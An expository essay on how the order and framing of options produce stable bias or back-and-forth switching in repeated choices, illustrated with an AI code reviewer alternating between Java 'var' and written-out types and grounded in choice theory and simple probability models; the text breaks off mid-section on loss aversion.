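# Stable bias or back-and-forth switching: how the presentation of options shapes repeated choice

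## Repeated choice and the ways options can be presented

Many decisions recur. A shopper picks between the same two brands every week, and a program compares the same two versions of a file each time somebody edits it. How the options are presented, such as their order on the page or the words attached to them, can influence each decision. Over many repetitions, that influence can push the chooser the same way every time or make the chooser switch back and forth.

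An example from programming shows both. In the language Java every variable has a type, which fixes the kind of thing the variable can hold. A programmer can write the type out, or can put the short word `var` in its place:

`ArrayList<String> names = new ArrayList<String>();`

`var names = new ArrayList<String>();`

An AI code reviewer, a program that comments on changes to software, reads the line with the written-out type and recommends `var`. The programmer accepts. The next time the reviewer runs, it reads `var` and recommends writing out the type. The programmer accepts again, which restores the original line.

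A first-place reviewer has a different fault. When a tool prints both versions of the line and the reviewer must choose which one the project should keep, this reviewer picks whichever is on top. The tool always puts the written-out type on top, so the first-place reviewer is consistently biased and may be consistently wrong, but it doesn't undo its own work, as the switching reviewer does by recommending a change every time.

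The choice does not affect how the program runs. The compiler, which translates the code for the machine, works out the missing type, and the variable then behaves exactly as it would with the type written out, according to OpenJDK's *Local Variable Type Inference*, a set of answers from the project that develops Java. The choice does affect readability, and programmers disagree about which option is better. Marks (2018), in *Local Variable Type Inference*, a style guide for the same feature, reports that some welcome the brevity while others miss the information, and he concludes that "both groups are right". When neither option has a strong case, even a small influence from how they are presented may decide the choice.

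### Rounds, presentations and biases

A *round* is one occasion on which an agent decides a question it faces repeatedly. The agent can be a person, an animal or a program. When a code reviewer checks the same line of code several times, each check is a round.

The *presentation* is everything about how the options appear other than the options themselves, such as their order, labels and wording. Economists have a similar concept, the "frame". In *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) describe a decision by a pair, where A is the set of alternatives and f is the frame, meaning observable information that is "irrelevant in the rational assessment of the alternatives" but still affects the choice. Their examples include the order of candidates on a ballot and the option that an online shop marks as the default. "Presentation" is slightly broader than "frame" because it includes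 order and labels even when they don't affect anyone's choice.

Salant and Rubinstein also warn that some information around a choice is relevant and should not count as a frame. In code, for example, a note above the line that the team's older compiler does not support `var` is a reason to write out the type, so a reviewer that responds to it is not showing bias.

A *fixed presentation* is identical in every round. The first-place reviewer has one, because the written-out type is on top each time. A *choice-dependent presentation* changes with what the agent chose in the round before, and this is the switching reviewer's situation. The point is easy to miss, because the instruction to the switching reviewer may be the same in every round, word for word: suggest an improvement to this line. The presentation changes anyway. Once the programmer has accepted the last recommendation, the other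 version sits in the place of the line under review. (A tool that shuffles the order at random gives a presentation that is neither fixed nor choice-dependent.)

In that situation, the *current option* is the one in force at the start of a round, usually because the agent chose it last time. The *proposal* is the option that would replace it. When the file contains `var`, `var` is the current option and the written-out type is the proposal. These roles switch after the next accepted recommendation.

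*Positional bias* is a tendency to favour whatever stands in a given place, such as first or last. *Change bias* is a tendency to favour the proposed option because it is proposed. Its opposite, *status quo bias*, is a tendency to favour the current option because it is current. In Salant and Rubinstein's simple model of status quo bias, each alternative a has a value u(a), the default x also has a bonus β(x), and the agent keeps the default whenever u(x) + β(x) is at least as large as u(a) for every other alternative a. A positive bonus produces status quo bias, and a negative one would describe change bias.

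The *value gap* is how much better the agent would judge one option to be than the other if it had no bias. Suppose that, without the influence of order or labels, the reviewer would find `var` slightly better in the line above because the right-hand side already names the type. The value gap is then small and favours `var`. In a line where the right-hand side gives no hint of the type, the gap might well favour the other option.

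The table follows the two reviewers over four rounds.

| Round | First-place reviewer: version on top | First-place reviewer picks | Switching reviewer: current option | Switching reviewer picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | written-out type | written-out type | written-out type | `var` |
| 2 | written-out type | written-out type | `var` | written-out type |
| 3 | written-out type | written-out type | written-out type | `var` |
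| 4 | written-out type | written-out type | `var` | written-out type |

The switching reviewer's picks form a *two-cycle*, a sustained, regular alternation between two options (A, B, A, B). The first-place reviewer ends up with written-out types in every file, whatever was there before. This is neither a two-cycle nor *lock-in*, which means staying with whichever option one started from, better or worse. A reviewer with a strong status quo bias would show lock-in, keeping `var` in the files where it found `var` and written-out types everywhere else, so its results would depend on the starting point.

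In practice, different biases can produce the same choices. Review tools commonly show the existing line above the suggested one. In that layout, an agent that favours the last option and an agent that favours the new option will choose identically, and nobody can tell them apart until the layout changes. A positional bias also does not guarantee a steady answer, because the result depends on whether the options keep their positions between rounds. A simple model gives the exact conditions under which the agent settles on one option or alternates.

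### Order flips and reversals

Two observations are easy to confuse because both show the same agent preferring A to B on one occasion and B to A on another.

An *order flip* occurs when the same two options, shown in opposite orders in two separate trials, lead to different choices. For example, a tester prints the written-out type above `var` in one trial and below it in the other, and records the reviewer's pick each time. The code is the same in both trials, and the reviewer carries nothing over from one to the other. The tester could therefore run the trials in either sequence, or at the same time on two computers, without changing what the result means.

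A *reversal* is a later choice that undoes the agent's own earlier choice in one continuing sequence. For example, the reviewer recommends `var` on Monday and the programmer changes the line, then on Thursday the reviewer recommends the written-out type and the programmer changes it back. These rounds could not have happened in the opposite order, because Thursday's question, whether to replace `var`, arises only because the programmer made Monday's change.

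Order flips and back-and-forth switching can each occur without the other. The first-place reviewer produces an order flip whenever a tester swaps the lines, but it never reverses itself in daily use, where the order never changes. The switching reviewer alternates when it works on a real file. If a tester instead presents the two versions as plain alternatives, with neither marked as the existing line, it may choose `var` in both orders and produce no order flip.

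The rate of order flips is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will undo its own decisions, because that also depends on how the tool presents the options. If the tool moved the last accepted version to the bottom of the list, the reviewer that picks whichever version is listed first would find the other version on top every time and reverse its previous choice.

A single reversal need not be a fault. A reviewer that has since read more of the file may have a good reason to go back. Chance can also produce a reversal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred independent experts, notes that AI systems sometimes "produce inconsistent outputs even when given identical or similar inputs". The same goes for a single order flip. A choice that keeps following the place or the role rather than the option, over many trials or rounds, points to a bias.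 A long two-cycle is harder to justify than a single reversal, because the merits of `var` are unlikely to rise and fall every other round.

### What a language model can know of its last choice

The reviewers in the example run on a large language model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as an AI model trained on large amounts of text to perform language tasks, such as generating or summarising text. Human reviewers usually remember what they advised last week, but a language model that a program calls afresh in each round may have only the *prompt*, the input it receives for that call.

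Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who connect their software to Claude models, describes the connection as "stateless," meaning that the software sends the full conversation history with every request. The programmer may write the earlier replies in that history instead of using Claude's. So the model's only evidence that it recommended `var` on Monday is a statement in the prompt that it did. Anthropic offers a trial option that stores the conversation between requests, but a stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request, too soon to connect Monday's review with Thursday's.

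The products differ in how much they carry over. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes the company as saying that each new session of a long-running agent "begins with no memory of what came before", a gap Anthropic tried to fill with additional machinery. GitHub warns in its documentation that the Copilot code reviewer does not see people's replies to its comments, and that on a second review it may repeat comments that someone has already resolved or voted down. Copilot's coding agent, however, does keep context from its previous session when it starts a new one on the same pull request (a set of changes awaiting approval), according to GitHub.

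If the options were always presented the same way, a reviewer with no memory would give the same answer each time, chance aside, so forgetting alone would not make it alternate. But the file holds the result of the last choice, which changes how the options are presented next time. When the switching reviewer sees the file on Thursday, it has no record of Monday's advice and treats the `var` in the line as the thing to improve. The prompt contains no indication that the reviewer's own advice put `var` there.

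Agents that decide again at every step often meet this situation. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The program sends the model a prompt, and the model outputs either a final answer or an action to take, such as running a command. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. An agent could go through hundreds of such actions before it answers the user once, and any of those queries can reopen a question that an earlier one had settled. The prompt also grows with each action, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the conversation becomes too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter set of items that represents it. In an early version this was a written summary; now it includes an encrypted item meant to preserve the model's understanding.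 Either way, the reason for a small decision about `var` could be lost.

Revision of text has the same structure. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) describes how users commonly ask a model to improve a draft and then feed each improved version back to the same model. From the second round on, the current option is therefore always the model's own work. A model that answers a question only once can be biased, but it can't reverse itself because it has no earlier answer.

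### Why the two faults need separate treatment

Testers often measure this kind of unreliability with a consistency score. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines *position consistency* as the stability of a judgment after the options swap places. For example, a tester might show each pair in the usual layout, with the existing line above and the suggested line below, and then exchange the two lines. The first-place reviewer picks the upper line both times, while the switching reviewer picks the lower line, where the suggestion normally appears. Each chooses a different version after the swap, so both score zero. The score therefore doesn't distinguish the first-place reviewer, who would leave a real file unchanged, from the switching reviewer, who would keep changing it.

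The costs differ. With the first-place reviewer, the project pays the value gap on every line where the top version is the worse one, and then the matter rests. With the switching reviewer, the better version is in force about half the time, so the loss in quality may be slight. The expense lies in the rounds themselves, each of which takes an edit, a new run of the tests and somebody's attention. Anthropic sells a reviewer that can start again after every push, that is, every time a programmer uploads new changes, and Anthropic's *Code Review* puts the average price of one review at 15 to 25 dollars. At that rate ten rounds over `var` would cost 150 to 250 dollars and leave the line exactly as it was. (By default that product looks for bugs and leaves matters of style alone, so a team would have to ask for this kind of comment.)

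A reviewer that switches back and forth is easier to detect in a log than one that favors the first option, provided someone reads the entries in sequence. Each comment looks sensible on its own, but every second edit reverses the one before it. Users of such tools do report reviewers that undo their own advice. A reviewer that favors the first option makes the same decision many times in a row, but so would a reviewer with a sound preference for written-out types. The only way to tell these two apart is to deliberately swap the order of the options.

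The usual remedy for positional bias, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is to ask for each judgment in both orders, accept the verdict if the two agree and record a tie if they do not. This works for the first-place reviewer, because every comparison becomes a tie and the top line loses its advantage. But it misses the switching reviewer's fault if the labels "existing" and "suggested" move with the lines. That reviewer then picks the suggested line in both orders, so its verdict is accepted as consistent.

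A rule that stays in force across review rounds helps against reversals. A team can write its preference about `var` into the standing instructions that GitHub lets Copilot's reviewer read. Anthropic suggests having the reviewer hold back new minor comments after the first review and post only important findings, which "stops a one-line fix from reaching round seven on style alone". Such a rule doesn't correct positional bias, so if the first answer was wrong because of the position of the options, the rule preserves that answer.

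Older tools avoid switching back and forth between two options by applying a fixed setting. JetBrains' *ReSharper for Visual Studio Code 2026.1 Help* describes a code checker that favors `var` by default and highlights every line that departs from the current setting. That setting may be a poor one for a given project, but the checker gives the same advice on every run until somebody changes the setting.

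## When a biased chooser settles and when it alternates: a simple model

A deterministic choice rule assigns exactly one output to each possible input. The input is everything the agent receives in a round, meaning the two options and their presentation, and the output is the option it picks. If the presentation is fixed, the input is the same in every round, so the agent always picks the same option. This is true of any deterministic rule, however biased. If the agent picks A in one round and B in the next, its input must have changed.

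The agent's last choice often changes how the options are presented next. Suppose the input to the choice rule depends only on which option is current. The rule then reduces to an *update map*, which takes the current option to the next one. With two options, there are only four update maps.

| Pick when A is current | Pick when B is current | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A from then on |
| B | B | B from then on |
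| A | B | lock-in |
| B | A | two-cycle |

A longer pattern such as A, A, B, A, A, B is impossible here, because the agent would have to follow A sometimes with A and sometimes with B.

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to text. They asked language models to paraphrase a sentence, then to paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. A text that paraphrasing leaves unchanged is a *fixed point*, and a closed loop of texts is a *limit cycle*. Longer loops were possible because a sentence can be worded in many ways, but the researchers mostly found loops of two, with each paraphrase resembling the one from two rounds earlier.

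### When a bias outweighs the value gap

Let d be A's unbiased value minus B's, so d is negative when B is better. The value gap is |d|.

If A is always presented first and first place adds a bonus b, the agent picks A whenever d + b is above 0. Suppose B is better by 1. With a bonus of 2, d + b = −1 + 2 = 1, and the agent wrongly picks A in every round. With a bonus of 0.5, the sum is −0.5 and the agent correctly picks B, because the bias causes errors only when it exceeds B's advantage.

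Now remove the bonus for first place and give the proposal a bonus c. This is the status quo model of Salant and Rubinstein with the sign turned round. When A is current, the agent switches to B if c is greater than d. When B is current, it switches to A if c is greater than −d. It makes both switches exactly when c exceeds |d|, and the result is a two-cycle. It makes neither when c is below −|d|, which is lock-in. Anywhere between those limits the better option wins and then stays. (At the limits themselves the agent faces a tie, and the outcome depends on how it breaks ties.)

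With a gap of 0.5, for example, c = 2 produces a two-cycle, c = −2 produces lock-in, and c = 0.3 leads to the better option. If the two options are equal, any positive c produces a two-cycle. Back-and-forth switching should therefore appear first on questions where the options are nearly equal, such as whether to use `var` or write out the type. A reviewer with a mild change bias could be consistent on serious bugs and still switch back and forth on style.

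### How a positional bias turns into a change bias

An agent that favors a position in the list, regardless of which version is new, can behave as if it had a change bias. In a tool that prints the current version first and the proposal second, an agent with a bonus of 2 for last place gives that bonus to the proposal in every round. It therefore behaves as if c were 2 and alternates whenever the gap is below 2. An agent with a bonus of 2 for first place behaves as if c were −2 and settles on one version.

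An agent can have both kinds of bias, and their effects add. With a first-place bonus b and a change bias c, the proposal's net bonus is c − b when the current version comes first and c + b when the proposal comes first. Suppose both b and c are 1. When the current version comes first, the biases cancel and the agent chooses purely on merit. If a designer puts the proposal first, its net bonus becomes 2 and the agent starts to alternate on every question with a gap below 2. Measuring the net bonus in both layouts separates the two biases, since the average of the two figures is c and half the difference is b.

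An agent can also settle or alternate without bonuses, depending on how good the options are. Salant and Rubinstein describe a rule, which they take from Herbert Simon, for choosing from a list: take the first option whose value is above some threshold, and if none is, take the last. Suppose the current version is listed first and the proposal last. If both are above the threshold, the agent is locked in to the current version. If only one is, the agent ends up with that one. If neither is, it takes the proposal each time it is asked, which produces a two-cycle.

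### What else can make an agent alternate

It is tempting to conclude that alternation requires a choice-dependent presentation. Strictly, that needs four assumptions:

1. The rule is deterministic and stays the same from round to round.
2. The agent carries nothing over between rounds except what the presentation contains.
3. The options and the evidence about them do not change.
4. Nothing but the agent's own choices changes the presentation.

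Given these assumptions, if the agent's pick differs from its last one, its input must have changed, and only its own choices could have changed it. The choice responsible need not be the most recent one. For example, if a tool always put the version picked two rounds ago on top, an agent that picks the top version could alternate between A and B forever after starting with one of each.

Without the fourth assumption, an outside schedule can cause the switching. A tool that swaps the order of the two lines every time it runs will make the first-place reviewer pick A, B, A, B, even though the order does not depend on the reviewer's earlier choices. A tool that shuffles the order at random will make the same reviewer switch irregularly, in about half the rounds.

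New evidence can justify a reversal, but one new fact produces only one reversal. To produce sustained alternation, the evidence has to keep changing which option it favours. For example, an unbiased shopper who buys whichever of two brands is on offer will alternate if the shops alternate their offers.

People also carry memory between rounds. In *Persistent activity in human parietal cortex mediates perceptual choice repetition bias*, Urai and Donner (2022) had 60 people watch pairs of moving dot patterns and judge whether the motion in the second was stronger or weaker than in the first. The correct answers came in random order, so earlier choices were no guide to the next one, and any leaning towards repeating or alternating came from the person. 34 people tended to repeat their choices, 25 tended to alternate, and one was exactly even. These tendencies were fairly stable when the researchers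 tested the same people two to four weeks later. They were still well short of a two-cycle, and only 12 people in each group differed from an even split by a statistically significant amount over the long run of difficult judgments.

The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy with a language model. Most products pick each *token*, a short piece of text, partly at random. Answers can still vary at a "temperature" of zero, the setting meant to remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which one model was asked the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

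The cause is rounding. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the computer adds long lists of numbers. Because it rounds as it adds, a different order can give a slightly different sum. When the company's engineers made the order independent of the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The core argument still holds, but "the same input" has to include how busy the server is.

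Such tiny differences can decide a choice only when the options were already nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's output alone and in a batch of 32, over 32,640 tokens. The top token changed 62 times, always when the two best candidates had scored within 0.05 of each other. Only 4.3% of the tokens were that close.

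### Adding chance to the choice

To include chance, we can replace the firm rule with a probability. If A's total advantage over B, including bonuses, is x, the agent picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is the logistic rule with scale 1. This probability is 50% when x is 0, 73% when x is 1 and 88% when x is 2.

Statisticians have long used rules of this kind to compare items in pairs. *DIAL* (2026), which presents a method for correcting language models that act as judges, traces the version with a term for presentation order to Davidson and Beaver (1977). Ordinary logistic regression software can fit it, as *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes. A bonus of 2 is large but realistic, since the position terms that Xu, Zeng and colleagues estimated for fifteen language-model judges in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) range from −2.40 to +1.74.

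Suppose A is better than B by 0.5 and the agent has a change bias of 2. When B is current, the proposal's advantage is 2 + 0.5, and the agent switches with probability 0.924. When A is current, the advantage is 2 − 0.5, and the probability is 0.818. In the long run the agent must leave A as often as it returns to it, so A's share of the rounds times 0.818 equals B's share times 0.924. A is therefore the current option 53% of the time. *Why memory matters*, an explanation of processes that move at random between two states, gives the general formula. Weighting the two probabilities by these shares gives a switching rate of about 0.87. The correlation between one choice and the next is 1 − 0.818 − 0.924, or about −0.74.

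By comparison, a fixed presentation might give the worse option the favoured place and a bonus of 2. That option then has a net advantage of 1.5, so the agent picks it with probability 0.818 in every round, regardless of the previous round. Successive choices therefore have zero correlation, and they differ with probability 2 × 0.818 × 0.182, or about 0.30.

| Agent (gap of 0.5) | Leaves the better option | Leaves the worse option | Share of rounds with the better option | Switching rate | Correlation of successive choices |
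|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change bias, c = 2 | 0.818 | 0.924 | 0.53 | 0.87 | −0.74 |
| Status quo bias, c = −2 | 0.076 | 0.182 | 0.71 | 0.11 | +0.74 |
| Worse option always in the favoured place, b = 2 | 0.818 | 0.182 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0 |
| No bias | 0.378 | 0.622 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0 |

Perhaps surprisingly, the agent with the status quo bias spends more of its time on the better option than the unbiased agent does. Both sometimes leave the better option by chance, but the agent with the status quo bias rarely moves, and it is 2.4 times as likely to leave the worse option as the better one, compared with 1.6 times for the unbiased agent. The drawback is that an agent with this bias that starts on the worse option stays there for about five rounds on average.

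Chance also makes shuffling the order, a common remedy for positional bias, less effective. With a first-place bonus of 2, the agent picks A with probability 0.924 when A is on top and 0.182 when it is below, which averages to 0.553. The agent no longer favors the wrong option, but it picks A only slightly more often than a coin flip would, while an unbiased agent would pick A with probability 0.622. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of this loss for language-model judges. Let D be the probability that a judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the probability that it picks the second. Averaging over both orders removes the preference for one position but multiplies the judge's response to small differences in quality by roughly 1 − D². A bonus of 2 makes D about 0.76, which leaves a little over two fifths of the response.

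### What a log would show

If each choice is independent of the one before and the agent picks A with probability p, the switching rate is 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. A rate well above one half therefore rules out a fixed presentation combined with chance. Even in a log of 21 picks, which gives 20 opportunities to switch, the agent with the change bias would switch about 17 times and the one with the fixed positional bonus about 6.

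A low switching rate is less informative, because both a positional bias and a status quo bias produce one. The correlation distinguishes them, since it is zero for a positional bias and positive for a status quo bias. If the agent never switches, the correlation can't be calculated, and the experimenter has to change the starting option to see whether the agent stays with that one too.

Wang and colleagues score periodicity by how closely each text matches the text from two rounds before. A perfectly alternating sequence would get the highest score, but so would one that never changes. They can tell the two apart only because they also compare neighbouring rounds, which differ only in the alternating sequence.

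A logistic regression can divide the agent's behaviour into a constant part and a part that depends on the last choice. *Adaptive biasing of action-selective cortical build-up activity by stimulus history* does this for judgments of motion. Suppose the last choice is coded as +1 for A and −1 for B. For the agent with the change bias, the log-odds of picking A are −1.5 after A and +2.5 after B. The constant part is the average, 0.5, which is the value gap. The coefficient on the last choice is −2, which is the change bias with its sign reversed.

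The same regression on the agent with the fixed positional bonus gives a constant of −1.5 and no dependence on the last choice. That constant combines a gap of 0.5 in favour of A with a bonus of 2 in favour of B. Nothing in the log can separate the two, and adding rounds in the same order would not help. Xu and colleagues make the general point that the position term can be estimated only because the order varies within a pair.

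Simple counts can also hide a dependence on the previous choice. In *Opposite effects of choice history and evidence history resolve a paradox*, 34 observers repeated their last choice 50.6% of the time on average, which looks like chance. Once a regression took the previous evidence into account, 31 of the 34 leaned toward their previous choice. Pooling can hide a dependence in a review log too. If a reviewer alternates on half the lines in a project and keeps making the same choice on the other half, the pooled switching rate is near one half, so each line needs its own count.

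An outside schedule, memory inside the agent and a choice-dependent presentation can all produce A, B, A, B, so a log of undisturbed rounds cannot show why successive choices depend on each other. Rejecting a recommendation helps distinguish these causes. Suppose the file contains A, the reviewer recommends B, and the programmer declines. A reviewer that responds to what is in the file will recommend B again next time. A reviewer that alternates from memory of its own last pick would choose A, and so would one that follows a schedule which swaps the order every round.

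### What each fault costs

Let g be the value gap and k the loss from one switch. A stable wrong choice loses g per round. A two-cycle loses g/2 + k per round on average, because the worse option is in force half the time and there is a switch every round. The two-cycle is worse only if k is greater than g/2.

Suppose that the less readable version of a line adds 6 minutes to a team's reading between one review and the next, and that a change takes 10 minutes to make, test and approve. Over 20 rounds, the stable wrong choice adds 120 minutes. The two-cycle adds an average of 3 minutes of reading and 10 minutes of changes per round, or 260 minutes in all. If a change takes only 2 minutes, the two-cycle adds 5 minutes per round, or 100 in all. The team loses less time with the alternating reviewer whenever a change takes less than 3 minutes.

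The review fee is not part of k if the team pays for a review every night anyway, because the fee is then the same in both cases. If every accepted change triggers another paid review, k includes the fee, which would be much larger than the cost of the reading time at the prices Anthropic quotes for its reviewer.

The comparison also favors the two-cycle, because it assumes that the stable choice is wrong. When the order of the options is unrelated to their merits, a strong positional bias picks the better one about half the time. Its average loss over many questions is g/2 per round with no switching, which is less than the loss from a two-cycle at any positive k. Lock-in from a random starting point gives the same average loss. For a single question, where the stable choice may well be wrong, chance moves the dividing line a little. With the probabilities in the table, the agent with the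 change bias loses 0.47g + 0.87k per round and the agent with the positional bonus loses 0.82g + 0.30k, so the change bias is worse when k is above about 0.6g.

### Requiring a proposal to win by a margin

A tool can stop a two-cycle by accepting a change only if the proposal wins by more than a margin m. When A is current, B wins by c − d, and when B is current, A wins by c + d. The smaller of these is c − |d|, so if m is at least that large, the tool refuses one of the two switches and the cycle stops. A margin of c is enough for every pair.

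A margin can block real improvements. A proposal that is better by g wins by g + c, so it passes only if g is greater than m − c. If m equals c, every real improvement passes. A team that sets m = 3 against a change bias of 2 will turn down every improvement of 1 or less, and will lose the value of that improvement in each round that follows. In practice c probably varies from one kind of question to another, so a margin large enough for the questions with the strongest bias will be too large for the rest.

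If the agent reports scores, the scores from a two-cycle show how large the margin should be. Say the reviewer rates `var` 1.5 points above the written-out type on Monday, then rates the written-out type 2.5 points above `var` on Thursday. The average of the two leads, 2, is the change bias. Half their difference, 0.5, is the value gap, which favours the written-out type because its lead was larger. A margin of 2 would allow Thursday's change and block Monday's.

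If an agent gives only a verdict, the tool has to ask it the same question many times. Under the logistic rule, a margin of 2 means a win rate of 88%, so the tool would accept a change only if the proposal won more often than that over many independent trials. In the example, the better option wins 92% of the time and passes, while the worse one wins 82% and fails. Telling those rates apart reliably takes a few hundred trials, which is a lot for a decision about `var`.

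With a single noisy score per round, a margin equal to the bias only cancels the change bias, so the agent still switches in 47% of rounds, as in the "no bias" row of the table. Doubling the margin to 4 reduces this to 11%, as in the row for status quo bias. An exact guarantee is possible if the noise has a known limit. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty derive a similar guarantee for tokens. If noise can shift each score by at most Q, the leader may drop by Q while the runner-up rises by Q, so a lead is safe only if it exceeds 2Q. By the same reasoning, a margin of c + 2Q prevents a tool from ever accepting both switches. They built their margin into the model's training as a penalty for narrow leads, which is weaker than a firm rule. The penalty reduced token changes by 35% and lowered accuracy by between 1.3 and 2.9 points.

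### An argument that always favours the other option

A change bias can come from reasoning that recommends the alternative whichever option one has, not only from habit or layout. The classic example is the two-envelope paradox, which Semret (2021) describes in *Resolving the two envelope paradox*. One envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and after picking one, you may swap. If your envelope contains X, the other contains either 2X or X/2, each apparently with probability one half. The other envelope is then worth (2X + X/2)/2 on average, or 1.25X, so by this reasoning you should swap.

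But after the swap, the same argument applies to the envelope you have just given up. Vázquez (2012), in *The two envelopes probability paradox*, notes that the other envelope seems to have the larger expectation whichever one was chosen first. Someone who acted on this in every round would swap back and forth in a two-cycle, expecting a 25% gain each time but never getting richer. Refusing to swap for an expected gain of less than 30% would end the cycle but would not correct the mistake in the argument.

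The mistake is that X stands for two different amounts. Suppose the envelopes contain 100 and 200 dollars. The other envelope is worth 2X only when X is 100, and X/2 only when X is 200. Swapping is therefore equally likely to gain or lose 100 dollars, and each envelope is worth 150 dollars on average.

The argument still fails if the envelope is opened first. X is then a definite amount, but "double or half, with equal probability" cannot be true of every amount one might find. Suppose the smaller sum is equally likely to be 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 dollars. Anyone who finds between 2 and 512 dollars gains 25% on average by swapping, and anyone who finds 1 dollar is sure to double it. Anyone who finds 1,024 dollars loses 512 by swapping, and although this happens only one time in twenty, it exactly cancels all the other gains on average.

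For some distributions with no upper limit, the other envelope does have the higher expected value whatever amount one finds. The average amount in both envelopes is then infinite, so no real supply of money could fill them. *Why do we change whatever amount we found in the first envelope* (2014) explains that someone who always swaps exchanges one amount with infinite expected value for another with the same distribution.

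The reasoning becomes sound if the first envelope gets 100 dollars and a coin toss then decides whether the second gets 200 or 50. The second is now worth 125 dollars on average, so someone holding the first should swap. They should not swap back, because the first is still worth 100. A good reason to switch to an option is also a reason not to switch back. A reviewer that recommends `var` because it is shorter, and later recommends the written-out type because it is more explicit, is right about both properties but has not compared the options on both at once.

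## What choice theory proves about choosing from the current option

The bonus model gives every option a number and adds a fixed amount for change. Economists who study choice from a *reference point*, which is whatever a person measures the alternatives against, such as the thing they already own, have reached similar results with weaker assumptions. In repeated choice, the reference point is the current option. The economists' theory uses rankings instead of numbers and covers any number of options, but it leaves out chance.

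### A separate ranking for each current option

Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Behavior*, describe an agent with a "book" of rankings. For each option, there is a page that ranks all the options as the agent sees them when that option is current. One extra page covers choices where nothing is current. The option the agent chooses becomes the current one, so it determines which page applies to the next choice.

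Two of their examples use the same pair of options, x and y. In one, the agent picks y when x is current and x when y is current, which is a two-cycle. In the other, the agent keeps whichever option is current, which is lock-in. Both agents regard x and y as equally good when neither is current, so a tester who presented the options that way could not tell the agents apart.

In another example, the agent never chooses the same option twice. The options are the whole numbers, and the agent always picks the largest one it can reach from its current number. If it can reach up to three times its current number, it goes from 1 to 3, then 9, then 27, and so on.

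All of these agents are consistent as long as the reference point stays fixed. Economists test consistency with the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. Under this axiom, roughly, an agent that picks x when y is available should not pick y and reject x from another set that contains both. Apesteguia and Ballester apply the axiom to each page separately and prove that an agent satisfies it exactly when some book of complete and transitive rankings describes its choices. The switching agent passes this test because its fault lies in how one page relates to the other, which testing each page separately cannot detect.

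### The condition that rules out a two-cycle

The simplest rule linking preferences under different current options is what Apesteguia and Ballester call Status Quo. If x is at least as good as y when y is current, then x is also at least as good as y when x is current, so an option good enough to switch to is good enough to keep. The switching agent breaks this rule because it switches from x to y but then prefers x once y is current.

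They prove in Theorem 4.7 that an agent that is consistent on each page obeys Status Quo exactly when it never goes through a strict cycle between two options. A cycle is strict if the agent was unwilling to keep at least one of the options it leaves. The proof takes one step, because breaking Status Quo means being willing to move from y to x and then insisting on moving back. The theorem therefore gives the exact condition for excluding a two-cycle, but no reason to think that any particular person or program meets it.

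The name Status Quo is slightly misleading, because in the bonus model the rule allows any change bias smaller than the value gap. The word "strict" also matters. Apesteguia and Ballester describe an agent with three options that finds x and y equally acceptable once it reaches either. Their conditions allow it to stay with x, stay with y or alternate between them forever. A chooser that is indifferent between `var` and the written-out type could alternate in the same way unless it has a rule that breaks ties in favour of the current option.

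A stronger axiom, from Masatlioglu and Ok's *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005), includes such a rule. Under this axiom, if the agent picks y from a set while something else is current, then y is the only option it picks from that set once y is current. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this excludes strict cycles of any length, provided the agent faces the same set of options in every round. Suppose a chain of choices starts at some option s and eventually returns to it. On the last step, the agent picked s while another option was current. By the axiom, it picks only s whenever s is current, so it would never have left s.

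### Stability that depends on the starting point

Apesteguia and Ballester define the *limit set* of a starting point to describe where an agent ends up. It contains every option that can be part of a repeating pattern reached from that start, and staying at one option counts as repeating. The switching agent's limit set contains both x and y, whichever it starts from. The locked-in agent's limit set contains only the option it starts from, x or y. The agent that keeps tripling its amount has no limit set.

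Getting the same limit set from every start requires a condition that runs in the opposite direction to Status Quo. If x is strictly better than y when x is current, x must also be strictly better when y is current. In the bonus model, this condition keeps a status quo bias smaller than the value gap, just as Status Quo keeps a change bias smaller than that gap.

However, combining the second condition with the full set of axioms for status quo bias removes the bias altogether. Suppose the agent strictly prefers x when it has x and strictly prefers y when it has y. The condition then implies that the agent also strictly prefers x when it has y, which is a contradiction. Only agents that use the same ranking whatever option is current satisfy both the condition and the axioms. A status quo bias that changes any decision between two options must therefore make the outcome depend on the starting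 option. An unbiased agent avoids both cycles and this dependence, so the dependence is a drawback of getting stability from a status quo bias in particular.

Whoever chooses the starting point then has some control over the result. Choosing which options are available can also affect it, as Apesteguia and Ballester show with a model of addiction. A person who consumes none of a drug likes a small amount best and a large amount least, but someone used to a small amount prefers a large one. If all three levels are available, the person moves from none to small to large and stays there. If the small amount is missing, the person stays at none. The results differ even though neither path contains a cycle. In the same way, a reviewer that would reject a complete rewrite might accept the same changes as a series of small edits.

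### Loss aversion stops two-cycles but not longer ones

A common explanation of status quo bias is *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences* (Munro and Sugden, 2001) examines the best-known theory based on loss aversion, developed by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In its simplest version, a person compares a bundle of goods with the current one, gives each gain or loss a value, and adds up the values.

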